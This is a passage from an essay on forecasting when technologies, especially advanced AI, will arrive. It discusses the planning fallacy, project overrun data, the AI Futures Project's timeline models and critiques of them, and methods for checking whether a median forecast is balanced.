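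Kokotajlo defended his method by arguing that the correction applies when someone imagines a series of steps and estimates how long they will take, but not when someone extrapolates a trend. He said that nobody halves the slope of a decades-long trend of steady improvement in computer chips or solar power to allow for Hofstadter's law. In his own forecast, the early dates came mostly from imagined steps and the late ones from trends, so he doubled the time only for the early ones. He could easily picture the technology arriving in 2025, two years away, and had doubled those two years to reach his median of 2027. He might be persuaded to add a few more years, but he found it very implausible that he should add fifteen.

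The methods give different results for a forecast with five equally likely dates, 2, 4, 6, 15 and 30 years away. The median is 6 years. Adding three years to every date makes it 9, and doubling every date makes it 12. If the forecaster doubles only the first two dates, which she got by imagining the steps involved, they become 4 and 8, and the median is 8. Only the change from 4 to 8 affects the median, because the date that moves from 2 to 4 is still earlier than the original median of 6.

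Kokotajlo's distinction seems right, but few forecasts are pure extrapolations. Someone has to decide what level of the trend corresponds to the milestone, which often means imagining how people would use the technology. Cotra suspected Kokotajlo of reasoning that because he could see how something would be done, it must be only a few years away. Kokotajlo partly agreed. He had assumed that at least one company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to advanced AI, and he now thought he had fallen for the planning fallacy.

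A trend also lasts only as long as its causes do. Cotra noted that AI companies had so far been able to increase their computing power quickly because they were spending little compared with what they could afford. She expected that within three or four years further growth would require building new data centres and chip factories, and progress would slow. A trend that depends on finishing ever larger buildings on schedule may be more exposed to the planning fallacy than its smooth history suggests.

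### Evidence on the planning fallacy

Buehler, Griffin and Ross ran the classic experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. The students who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7 per cent of the whole group met their own best estimate.

The students had also predicted when they would finish if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could". On average this date was 48.6 days away, and 48.7 per cent of them finished by then. Their worst-case dates were therefore close to medians, which they were about as likely to meet as to miss.

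In another of the experiments, students spoke their thoughts aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71 per cent of the thoughts were plans for the work, 3 per cent were about possible problems, and 7 per cent were about past experience. This supports Kokotajlo's view that the bias comes from imagining steps. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the bias, cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

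Correcting for the bias did not necessarily make predictions more accurate. Buehler and colleagues had some students recall when they had finished similar assignments and then write a plausible story in which the new one took its usual course. Sixty per cent of these students finished by their predicted date, compared with 29 per cent of those who got no such instructions. The average bias almost disappeared because some students had become too pessimistic, which offset the errors of those who were still too optimistic. But the typical error was just under two days with or without the instructions.

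The last experiment is the most relevant to people who forecast other people's work. Observers predicted when particular students would finish a short computer assignment. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. About two thirds of the students finished by the date the observers had given. A forecaster who watches a field from outside is in a similar position to these observers, and if she adds time because insiders are optimistic, she may overestimate how long the work will take.

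### Evidence from large projects

In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) sums up the record of very large projects in an "iron law": "Over budget, over time, over and over again." Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor, has spent much of his career comparing such projects with their plans.

For a median, the useful figures are the share of projects that overran and the median overrun, not the average. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) covers 245 dams built between 1934 and 2007. Eight in ten finished late, and schedules did not become more accurate over time. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) covers about 200 nuclear projects, mostly power stations. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared actual with estimated costs for 4,677 computing projects.

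| Projects | Measure | Median overrun | The long side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dams | Time | 27% | Mean overrun of 44% |
| Large dams | Cost | 27% | Mean overrun of 96% |
| Nuclear projects | Time | 40% | One in five above 104% |
| Nuclear projects | Cost | 67% | One in five above 202% |
| Computing projects | Cost | 0% | Mean overrun of 80% |

The computing projects are a clear example of skew that doesn't shift the median. On average they cost 1.8 times the estimate, yet overruns and underruns were about equally common. One small job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. A manager who raised every budget by 80 per cent would cover the average, but most of her budgets would be too high.

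The dams and nuclear projects differ because the median project was also late. For a dam planned to take ten years, a forecaster should put her median at 12.7 years. The mean overrun would give 14.4 years, which is too late for a median. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) reports that the typical project among 1,355 public computing projects was on budget but still took 24 per cent longer than planned.

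These records measure delays as a share of the planned time, so they support a correction that grows with the length of the forecast, as Erdil wanted. They do not support doubling the forecast time, because the median delays were between a quarter and two fifths of the plan, and even among the nuclear projects only about one in five took twice as long as planned.

### From projects to fields of research

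These figures are much less certain to apply to a whole technology. Project estimates often come from people who want the project to go ahead. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters may deliberately understate cost and time to win political approval, and Flyvbjerg describes a "survival of the unfittest" in which the worst projects get built instead of the best. A finished project is therefore being compared with a plan that may have won approval because it was too optimistic. A forecaster with nothing to sell doesn't have this motive to understate cost and time, though the head of a company raising money might.

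Projects and fields also differ in structure. A dam is finished only when every essential part is ready, while a field of research may need only one of several approaches to succeed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns in computing happen when a problem in one component causes problems in others that depend on it, and they reproduced the pattern in a simulation. A working fusion power station resembles a dam in this respect because it needs many interlocking parts, unlike a milestone that any of five laboratories could reach with any of three methods.

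The project figures may also be too mild. The nuclear and dam studies measure from the decision to build, when engineers already have a design and a site. Someone forecasting a technology that nobody yet knows how to make has much less information, so her errors should be larger, though not necessarily in the same direction. The computing study leaves out abandoned projects, and some technologies never arrive.

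*The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, 2025) gives forecasters a reason to doubt that their field is too unusual for any of this to apply. Projects that people rated 10 out of 10 for uniqueness had cost overruns 45 percentage points higher, on average, than projects rated 1. The ratings measured perceived uniqueness, and Flyvbjerg reports that every apparently unique project he and his colleagues investigated had precedents. AI and fusion research may not behave like construction, but a feeling that nothing comparable exists is weak evidence that the usual delays will not occur.

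The evidence generally applies best to the parts of a forecast that are projects, such as building a reactor, getting a licence or fitting out a factory, and poorly to discovering the method.

### Lifland's two corrections

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has twice added time for unknown unknowns, with different results. The first time, before 2022, he started from a report by Cotra and moved his median for advanced AI later, partly because of unknown unknowns and partly because he expected shortages of training data and environments. Then AI systems improved unexpectedly quickly on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. In 2022 he moved his median earlier, to about 2050, citing this result and Kokotajlo's work, and saying he had reconsidered his own hesitations.

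In 2025 Lifland made a similar correction to the formal model behind *AI 2027*. The model's date for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder, was December 2028, but his own median was 2030, partly to allow for unknown unknowns. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had chosen a later date, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. He planned to add time to the new model's dates too, but less, because the group had tested that model more thoroughly.

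The two corrections had different targets. In 2025 Lifland was allowing for mistakes in new and complicated software, and he later gave simple bugs and simple conceptual errors as examples. Before 2022 he was adding time to a forecast whose median was already distant, in a field where measured progress would soon exceed expectations.

Neither experience is a proper test. Lifland judged the second correction a success before the milestone arrived, by comparing it with his newer forecast. If the superhuman coder arrives before December 2028, the model's original date was too late, and the time he added made the forecast worse.

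### What would justify a one-sided correction

Kokotajlo's symmetry is a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who doesn't know how her estimates tend to go wrong. But she can learn whether unknown influences more often delay projects or speed them up, even without knowing what those influences are. The planners of the nuclear projects could not have listed everything that would delay them, but anyone with the record of earlier projects could have predicted that most would be late. *Reference class forecasting*, the method used in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, relies on such records. The forecaster collects similar past projects, measures how far each one missed its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate by the same proportion. Since the past results reflect every surprise that occurred, the adjustment covers unknown unknowns too. For a nuclear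 project planned to take ten years, the method gives an even chance of finishing within 14 years and an 80 per cent chance of finishing within 20.4.

A record of how earlier estimates turned out is the best justification for moving a median in one direction, provided that those estimates came from the same kind of reasoning as the new one. If eight in ten were too early, the forecaster should work out how much extra time would have left only half of them too early, and add that much to the new median. If most were too late, she should subtract time in the same way.

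Without a track record, a forecaster can still justify a correction if she can say what her estimate leaves out. If she reached her date by assuming that every step succeeds, the date is closer to a best case than to a median, and she should move it later. The same applies if she has to fall back on a slower route whenever her main argument fails. But if she assumed a single route when several would work, her date is too late.

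She also has to check whether the estimate already includes the correction. Kokotajlo arrived at 2027 after doubling the part of his forecast that needed correcting. A critic who saw only "four years" and doubled it for Hofstadter's law would have repeated that correction and applied it to the whole forecast.

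## What makes a forecasting model lean towards early or late dates?

A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns estimates about the present into an arrival date. Its main advantage over an unaided guess is that others can see what the date depends on. The AI Futures Project has published its models and their inputs since 2025, and critics have examined them closely, so these models are a good case for studying how a forecast comes to lean early or late.

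### A model with three inputs

The simplest of these models, from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, forecasts the Automated Coder. It starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a leading AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is $u$ today and $A$ when the Automated Coder arrives, and the doubling time is $D$, the wait is

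$$t = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{A-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, these estimates put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

Kokotajlo had to choose these inputs from conflicting evidence. When the AI company Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, they reported an average uplift of 4. A study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported uplift also rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5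 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly to defer to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The table shows how far the date moves when one input changes and the others stay at his medians.

| Input changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Doubling time of 2.5 months | 11 months |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 months |
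| Uplift of 4 today | 13 months |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 44 months |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | 25 months |

Halving the doubling time moves the date up to the summer of 2027, and doubling it moves the date back to early 2030. If Kokotajlo thought all three doubling times equally likely, his median wait would stay at 21 months and the mean would rise to 25, as with the uncertain speeds described earlier.

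Changing today's uplift by the same factor has a much more lopsided effect. Doubling it from 2 to 4 brings the milestone forward by eight months, but halving it to 1 leaves no speedup to double, so the milestone never arrives.

Forecasters can also easily enter the wrong kind of uplift. METR (2026) gives a formula for converting between two kinds. If researchers produce $M$ times as much code, spend a fraction $\beta$ of their time coding and gain nothing in the rest of their work, their overall output rises by a factor of $M^\beta$. If they spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, they are only 2.8 times as productive overall. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 8 gives a wait of 7 months, and an uplift of 2.8 gives a wait of 17 months.

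Kokotajlo's published median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than this calculation. That median came mostly from the project's full model, which has many more inputs and lets the doubling time shorten as the milestone approaches.

### The shape of the curve

The project's first model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, instead used an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR had found that the horizon was growing roughly exponentially. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he had given a 45 per cent probability to exponential growth, 45 per cent to faster growth and 10 per cent to slower growth.

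In the faster version, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take a finite time:

$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The next table compares the two curves, starting from the model's 15-minute horizon and leaving out any speedup from AI systems that help with research.

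| Horizon needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 working weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| About 8 working years | 16 | 72 months | 37 months |
| About 1,000 working years | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Lifland's estimate was ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks. On the faster curve this uncertainty hardly matters, because raising the requirement from eight years to a thousand adds only four months. Choosing that curve therefore brings the median forward and also removes most of the late dates that a forecaster would otherwise get from not knowing the requirement.

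A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized this curve in June 2025. One objection was that the date on which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly later doublings shorten. If the model started from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the horizon would still become infinite after 45 months.

The other main objection was that the data were not enough to distinguish this curve from others. titotal invented another curve with the same number of adjustable parameters, and the two fitted METR's measurements about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible justification, that gave dates for superhuman coding ranging from within a year to never. Because there were only eleven data points, titotal thought it wiser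 not to fit anything more complex than an exponential.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. They agreed that many lines fit the data, that their original case for faster growth had been underdeveloped and partly wrong, and that the recent speedup in the measurements was not strong evidence of faster growth. But they concluded that they should have given faster growth a probability above 45 per cent, and by August 2026 Lifland put it at about 90 per cent.

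Their argument is conceptual. An AI that beats human programmers at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If finite computing power and research can produce such an AI, the horizon has to reach infinity at some point, which exponential growth never does. They also argued that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a thousand-year task needs to learn little more to do a two-thousand-year one. Going from one minute to two, however, requires many separate pieces of knowledge.

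As for the nanoseconds, they replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how hard the next doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. That is a fair answer, but it means nobody can sensibly change one input without changing the other.

titotal found an infinite horizon absurd, since it seems to call for a task that would take a human forever. On Lifland's definition it requires only that the AI's success rate stays above the chosen level however long the tasks get. He still saw a real chance that the horizon would end up enormous but finite. The bigger gap in the argument is about timing. It gives a reason to think the curve bends upwards eventually, but the forecast needs it to bend before the Automated Coder arrives.

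Lifland tried to fill this gap from his own experience of coding. He estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much progress as the one before. Comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. He settled on 0.92 for the whole curve, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly. He told AXRP that the difficulty of setting this shape was one of the method's two biggest limitations.

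The assumed pattern of growth affects the date considerably. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a larger model that the project had built by December 2025. With Kokotajlo's inputs, it gave 2029 for the Automated Coder. When he changed only the growth assumption, making growth exponential, it gave 2034, or 2030 if the faster doubling of recent years continued. Changing only the factor by which doublings shorten can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

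This was one reason the project gave coding uplift the most weight in August 2026. Its forecasters also expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but the required level of uplift is much less uncertain than the required time horizon, so the exact shape of the curve matters less. A model can also produce a date within about a decade without an accelerating curve. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), software improves more slowly than exponentially, but most of the 40 sampled runs still reach 99 per cent automation of AI research by the early or middle 2030s.

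titotal's critique also turned up a plain mistake. A bug in the code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone, and correcting it moved the median about nine months later. With the other corrections that titotal, another critic and the project itself made, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. These errors leaned early overall, but modelling errors don't always. Lifland and Kokotajlo point to an earlier model by Davidson, whose median moved from about 2040 to about 2030 after corrections to some key inputs.

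### What the equations leave out

A model leans early if it leaves out something that slows progress, and late if it leaves out something that speeds it up. The 2025 models left out factors of both kinds.

With Lifland's median inputs and the faster curve, the first model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and its larger replacement gave December 2031. About two of those five years were added because AI contributed less to research before the milestone in the new model. The first model did not properly account for diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of software research would have kept progress twice as fast permanently, even as new ideas became harder to find. The bug also accounts for some of the two years. Slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, counting the computing power that experiments use added another, and revised estimates of other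 inputs added the last.

Lifland told AXRP that companies were expanding their spending and research staff at a pace they could not keep up into the 2030s, so progress should slow if powerful AI does not come soon. This slowdown lengthens the late tail of the forecast more than it moves the near dates. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's site, evidence for a later arrival could also leave the forecasters less sure of the date, because it spreads the probability over years in which computing power and staff grow slowly.

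The larger model still left out two things that mattered to Lifland. It did not account for the possible shortage of training data mentioned earlier, because its equations assumed that data improves in step with algorithms. This could make its dates too early. It also covered AI doing software research but not AI designing better chips, making them or speeding up the wider economy, which could make its dates too late. These other uses of AI would matter mostly after coding had been automated.

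Lifland corrected the same model in opposite directions for two milestones. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, his median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while his median for AI at the level of top human experts was about 1.5 years earlier. The two medians were roughly 5.5 years apart in the model and 2.5 years apart in Lifland's forecast. A critic who knew about only one of these corrections would have said that the model leaned early or late, depending on the milestone.

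| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Model | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Dec 2025 | Median, Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, Jan 2026 | Median, expert-level AI | About mid-2036 | Jan 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, Dec 2025 | Median, Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Halstead, Aug 2026 | Chance of Automated Coder by Jan 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, Aug 2026 | Chance of Automated Coder by Jan 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

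Brendan Halstead, who joined the project's published forecasts in August 2026, listed reasons to expect both earlier and later dates than the model's. The date could be earlier because the model left out early results suggesting that AI was already about as good as human experts at choosing research directions, and because its figures for data centre spending were out of date and probably too low. His reasons for a later date were that AI systems' unreliable reasoning and imperfect alignment with what people want might become the bottleneck, and that there could be unknown unknowns, for which he added an allowance.

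He found the model overconfident and cut its probabilities of arrival by 2030 and by 2035 by about ten percentage points each. This moved about ten percentage points from before 2030 to after 2035 and left the chance of arrival between those years at about 20 per cent. For the later step to expert-level AI, he capped the length in most simulated runs, because automated chip research would make a wait of more than five years unlikely. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case real research includes steps that the equations omit and nobody can speed up.

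Kokotajlo's adjustments show how much judgement goes into these forecasts. In December 2025 he felt strongly that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he trusted the model more than his intuition. He moved all the model's dates a year later, partly out of caution, and widened the distribution on both sides. By August 2026 he mostly accepted the model's date. He had become slightly more confident because calculations based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same answer.

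The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously steered the results towards what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs for the full model.

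### One run at median inputs

A forecaster can quickly get a date from a model by running it once with every input set to its median, but that date may not be the median of the forecast.

In the three-input model, the median forecast is close to the result of a single run at the median inputs. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 2.5, 5 or 10 months, and today's uplift is equally likely to be 1.25, 2 or 5. The nine combinations give waits from 6 to 62 months, with a median of 21 months, the same as the single run.

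In more complicated models, a single run with median inputs may not give the median forecast. One input to the first time-horizon model was the type of curve, which has no median, so a single run had to use one type or another. With Lifland's other inputs at their medians, the faster curve gave January 2027 and the exponential one gave September 2028. The median of the full set of simulations was August 2027.

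A single run can also hide a whole class of outcomes. The forecast from the December 2025 model depends heavily on whether better research judgement alone would make AI improve faster and faster once AI does all the research. In the single run, which uses Lifland's median inputs, it would not, because each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. But the doublings do get faster in 38 per cent of his simulations, so someone who saw only the single run would wrongly conclude that this acceleration can't happen in the model.

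The direction of the error depends on the model's structure. As in the earlier examples, a single run leans early if the model adds up stages with long late tails, and late if it has alternative routes to the same goal.

The project's website contributed to this confusion. Until January 2026, it first showed visitors a single run with Lifland's median inputs. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* treated that run as Kokotajlo's view, although he expected the milestones sooner than Lifland did. The AI Futures Project has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs. This corrects the attribution, but the default is still a single run rather than a median.

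### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Since August 2026, all the project's forecasts have been conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. Before that, the project's supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but its forecasters had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

The condition makes the forecast more useful for some purposes. An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if nobody did, and she can't learn that from a forecast that already includes her intervention.

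It also means that the median is not the date by which the milestone has an even chance of actually arriving. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a deliberate slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of arrival by the published median from 50 to 20 per cent. The overall chance of arrival by that date is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

The date with an even chance is therefore later. The correction can't make it earlier, since nothing can happen faster than is technically feasible. How much later it is depends on the forecaster. In August, Kokotajlo put 40 per cent of the probability into the 29 months after his median, so the missing 12 points might add less than a year. Lifland spread the same 40 per cent over four decades, so for him they could add several years.

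The words "conditional on" are also ambiguous. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly if left alone, and governments would intervene in 60 per cent of the fast futures and none of the slow ones. A forecaster who conditions literally on no intervention would give fast progress a 29 per cent chance, because this excludes most of the fast futures. A forecaster who instead asks how quickly AI would advance if nobody intervened would give it a 50 per cent chance. The second interpretation fits the project's wording better and gives the earlier median.

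## How can a forecaster test whether an estimate is balanced?

A forecaster can check her median long before anyone knows when the technology will arrive. If her median is the end of 2035, she should be equally happy to bet on either side of it at even odds. Suppose she can choose one of two tickets. The first pays $1,000 on 1 January 2036 if the technology has arrived, and the second pays $1,000 that day if it hasn't. If she would rather have the second, her real median is later than 2035. She can move the date until she no longer cares which ticket she gets.

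This equal-bet test works only if the money is worth the same to her in both futures. A fusion engineer who expects to lose her job if no plant is running by 2036 might choose the second ticket as insurance. She can avoid this problem by choosing a ticket for a stranger. She might also prefer a coin toss to both tickets because many people prefer known odds, but that has no bearing on whether her estimate is balanced. If she is indifferent between the tickets for every date between 2033 and 2038, her judgement is too coarse to determine whether the median should be 2034 or 2036.

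Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described a fuller interview for decision analysts in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975). The interviewer first asks for extreme values and for scenarios that could lead to even more extreme ones. Starting with a best guess is risky because people tend to stay close to the first number they name. The interviewer then picks a date, asks whether the forecaster would bet on arrival before or after it, and moves the date until she is indifferent. That date is her median. Dividing each half the same way gives the 25th and 75th percentiles. As a check, she should also be indifferent between betting that the arrival falls between those percentiles and betting that it falls outside them.

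A reader can try this with the figures in Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. If he means the ends of those years, he should be equally willing to bet on AGI arriving by 2027, in 2028–2034, in 2035–2045, or after 2045, because each period has a 25 per cent chance.

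Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI arriving in 2031, which is hard to reconcile with these percentiles. If 2026 and 2027 together hold 25 per cent of the probability, at least one of them holds 12.5 per cent or more. For 2031 to be the most likely year, it would need at least as much, leaving no more than 12.5 per cent for the other six years from 2028 to 2034. Alexander may only mean that 2031 suits the most typical story. A forecaster who finds the same pattern in her own numbers should ask whether she believes the percentiles or the most likely year.

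### A ledger of accelerating and delaying events

Choosing between bets shows a forecaster what she believes, but she may have overlooked something. To check, she can start from a baseline date and list events that would bring the technology forward or delay it. She then estimates how much each event would raise or lower the probability that the technology arrives by that date.

Alexander starts from the trend in METR's time horizons, which he expects to reach human level near the early end of his range. His one main argument for an earlier date is that AI could speed up AI research. He gives several arguments for a later date, including that progress may be harder at the top of the human range, where there is less training data, that AI may be unable to keep learning on the job, and that computing power may run short around 2028.

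The ledger below uses these arguments but not his probabilities. Its numbers are invented, for a forecaster whose median estimate, based on the trend alone, is the end of 2030.

| Event | Direction | Chance of the event | Share of those futures that cross the end of 2030 | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Earlier | 40% | 30% | 12 points |
| Progress slows at the top of the human range | Later | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
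| AI cannot keep learning on the job | Later | 15% | 20% | 3 points |
| Computing power runs short | Later | 40% | 5% | 2 points |

The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 becomes 50 + 12 − 9, or 53 per cent. The median moves slightly earlier, although three of the four arguments are for delay. If the forecaster halves the chance that AI greatly speeds up research, the total falls to 47 per cent and the median moves later. Alexander calls this speedup "one of the biggest blank spots in my model", so the forecaster's time is best spent on estimating that chance.

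Counting the arguments would have given the wrong answer here. If she split the shortage of computing power into shortages of chips, electricity and money, she would have five arguments for delay, but together they would still move her estimate by only nine points.

Alexander does some of this accounting when he estimates how long AI will take to spread through the economy. He gives an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90 per cent of them. He has one argument for a shorter gap, that AI can organize its own adoption, and one for a longer gap, regulation. He attributes almost all the probability beyond ten years to regulation, so if he stopped expecting regulatory delays, his median would be much shorter.

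A ledger can give the wrong total if its entries overlap. If the futures in which AI cannot keep learning are mostly the same ones in which progress slows at the top of the human range, the two delays together move fewer than seven points, because each future can be pushed past the date only once. Events on opposite sides can also interact. Alexander notes that a lack of computing power could stop AI from speeding up research, so a shortage would remove some of the 12 points as well as adding its own two. When the entries are large or closely connected, a simulation is safer than adding them up.

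The ledger should also leave out anything the baseline already includes, which is easy to miss when the baseline comes from someone else's forecast. Alexander, for example, mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Those dates already allow for a shortage of training data, so listing the shortage in the ledger would count it twice.

Alexander attributes part of his probability after 2045 to the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Such a doubt can also move the median, as Erdil's doubt about the computing-power model did. If the invented forecaster sees a 20 per cent chance of being this wrong, and is certain that the technology would then not arrive by 2030, the doubt removes ten points from the early half, more than her other three delays combined.

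### Asking for a year or for a probability

A forecaster can estimate the same distribution by asking either "What is the chance by 2045?" or "By what year is the chance 50 per cent?" If her beliefs are consistent, her answers to both kinds of question lie on one curve.

AI researchers often give different forecasts depending on whether a survey asks them for probabilities or years. The 2023 survey gave half its respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 34 years away in the first group's forecasts and 17 in the second's. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organization ran the survey again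 in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, before curve-fitting. By Adamczewski's figures, respondents asked to name years gave medians of 5 years for a 10 per cent chance, 20 years for 50 per cent and 50 years for 90 per cent. Those asked to name probabilities gave medians of 10 per cent within 10 years, 30 per cent within 20 and 50 per cent within 40. The gap was also large for one occupation, retail sales. Respondents asked for a probability gave a median 90 per cent chance of full automation by 2073, but at least 85 per cent of those asked when the chance would reach 90 per cent named an earlier year.

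Each researcher saw only one form of the question, so the survey does not show individuals contradicting themselves. A forecaster can answer both forms herself, preferably some days apart. If she answers 2043 to one and 2060 to the other, she has no general rule for choosing between them, but she knows that her median is uncertain by far more than the few years people often argue over. Averaging the two dates hides that uncertainty. The survey's headline date of 2047, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still cites, combines both groups.

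The gap may not appear for every subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities. But people asked for years could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier. Among the researchers, those asked for years gave a median date of 2100 for a 90 per cent chance, while those asked for a probability for 2100 gave a median of 70 per cent.

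A question can also leave out "never" by asking when a technology will arrive, assuming that it does. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the experts' 50 per cent at 2050 and 75 per cent at 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that 2050 is too early to be the panel's unconditional median.

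### Counting early and late arrivals

Once enough of her median dates have passed, a forecaster can check whether about half the technologies arrived by their median dates. Statisticians call this a *sign test* because it records only whether each technology came early or late, not by how much. For a milestone decades away, the wait would be too long, so she may instead look at how her forecast changes as news comes in.

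A forecaster should include every forecast whose median date has passed, even if the technology still hasn't arrived. If ten of her median dates have passed and four of the technologies arrived in time, her estimates are close to balanced. If she counted only technologies that exist, she would leave out most of those that missed their dates and wrongly conclude that her medians were too late. Adding technologies that arrived before a median date still in the future would cause the same error, because no technology with a future median date can be late yet.

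Ten forecasts can show only an extreme lean. If her medians are balanced, ten forecasts still split 7–3 or more unevenly 34 per cent of the time. Suppose the true share of late arrivals is $q$. The number of independent forecasts she needs to detect the lean is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real lean. For a lean of 70 to 30, $q$ is 0.7 and she needs about 47 forecasts. She would call her medians unbalanced if 31 or more of the 47 missed in the same direction. Detecting a lean of 80 to 20 takes about 20 forecasts, and detecting a lean of 60 to 40 takes about 194.

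Forecasts about a single field are rarely independent. One survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines asked for predictions on five AI benchmarks, and one unexpectedly good model could beat the forecasts on all five. If the average correlation between misses is $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 47 forecasts are worth fewer than five, and even a thousand would not be worth more than five. Asking more people does not help either, since three hundred experts who forecast the same milestone still have only one outcome between them.

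A forecaster could collect more independent outcomes by including forecasts from other fields, such as batteries, vaccines and railway tunnels. But the further she goes from her own field, the less she can learn about her forecasts in it. In practice, she will seldom have enough evidence to establish a moderate bias in one field, and six out of eight technologies arriving later than she estimated would not be enough.

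### Testing the rest of the distribution

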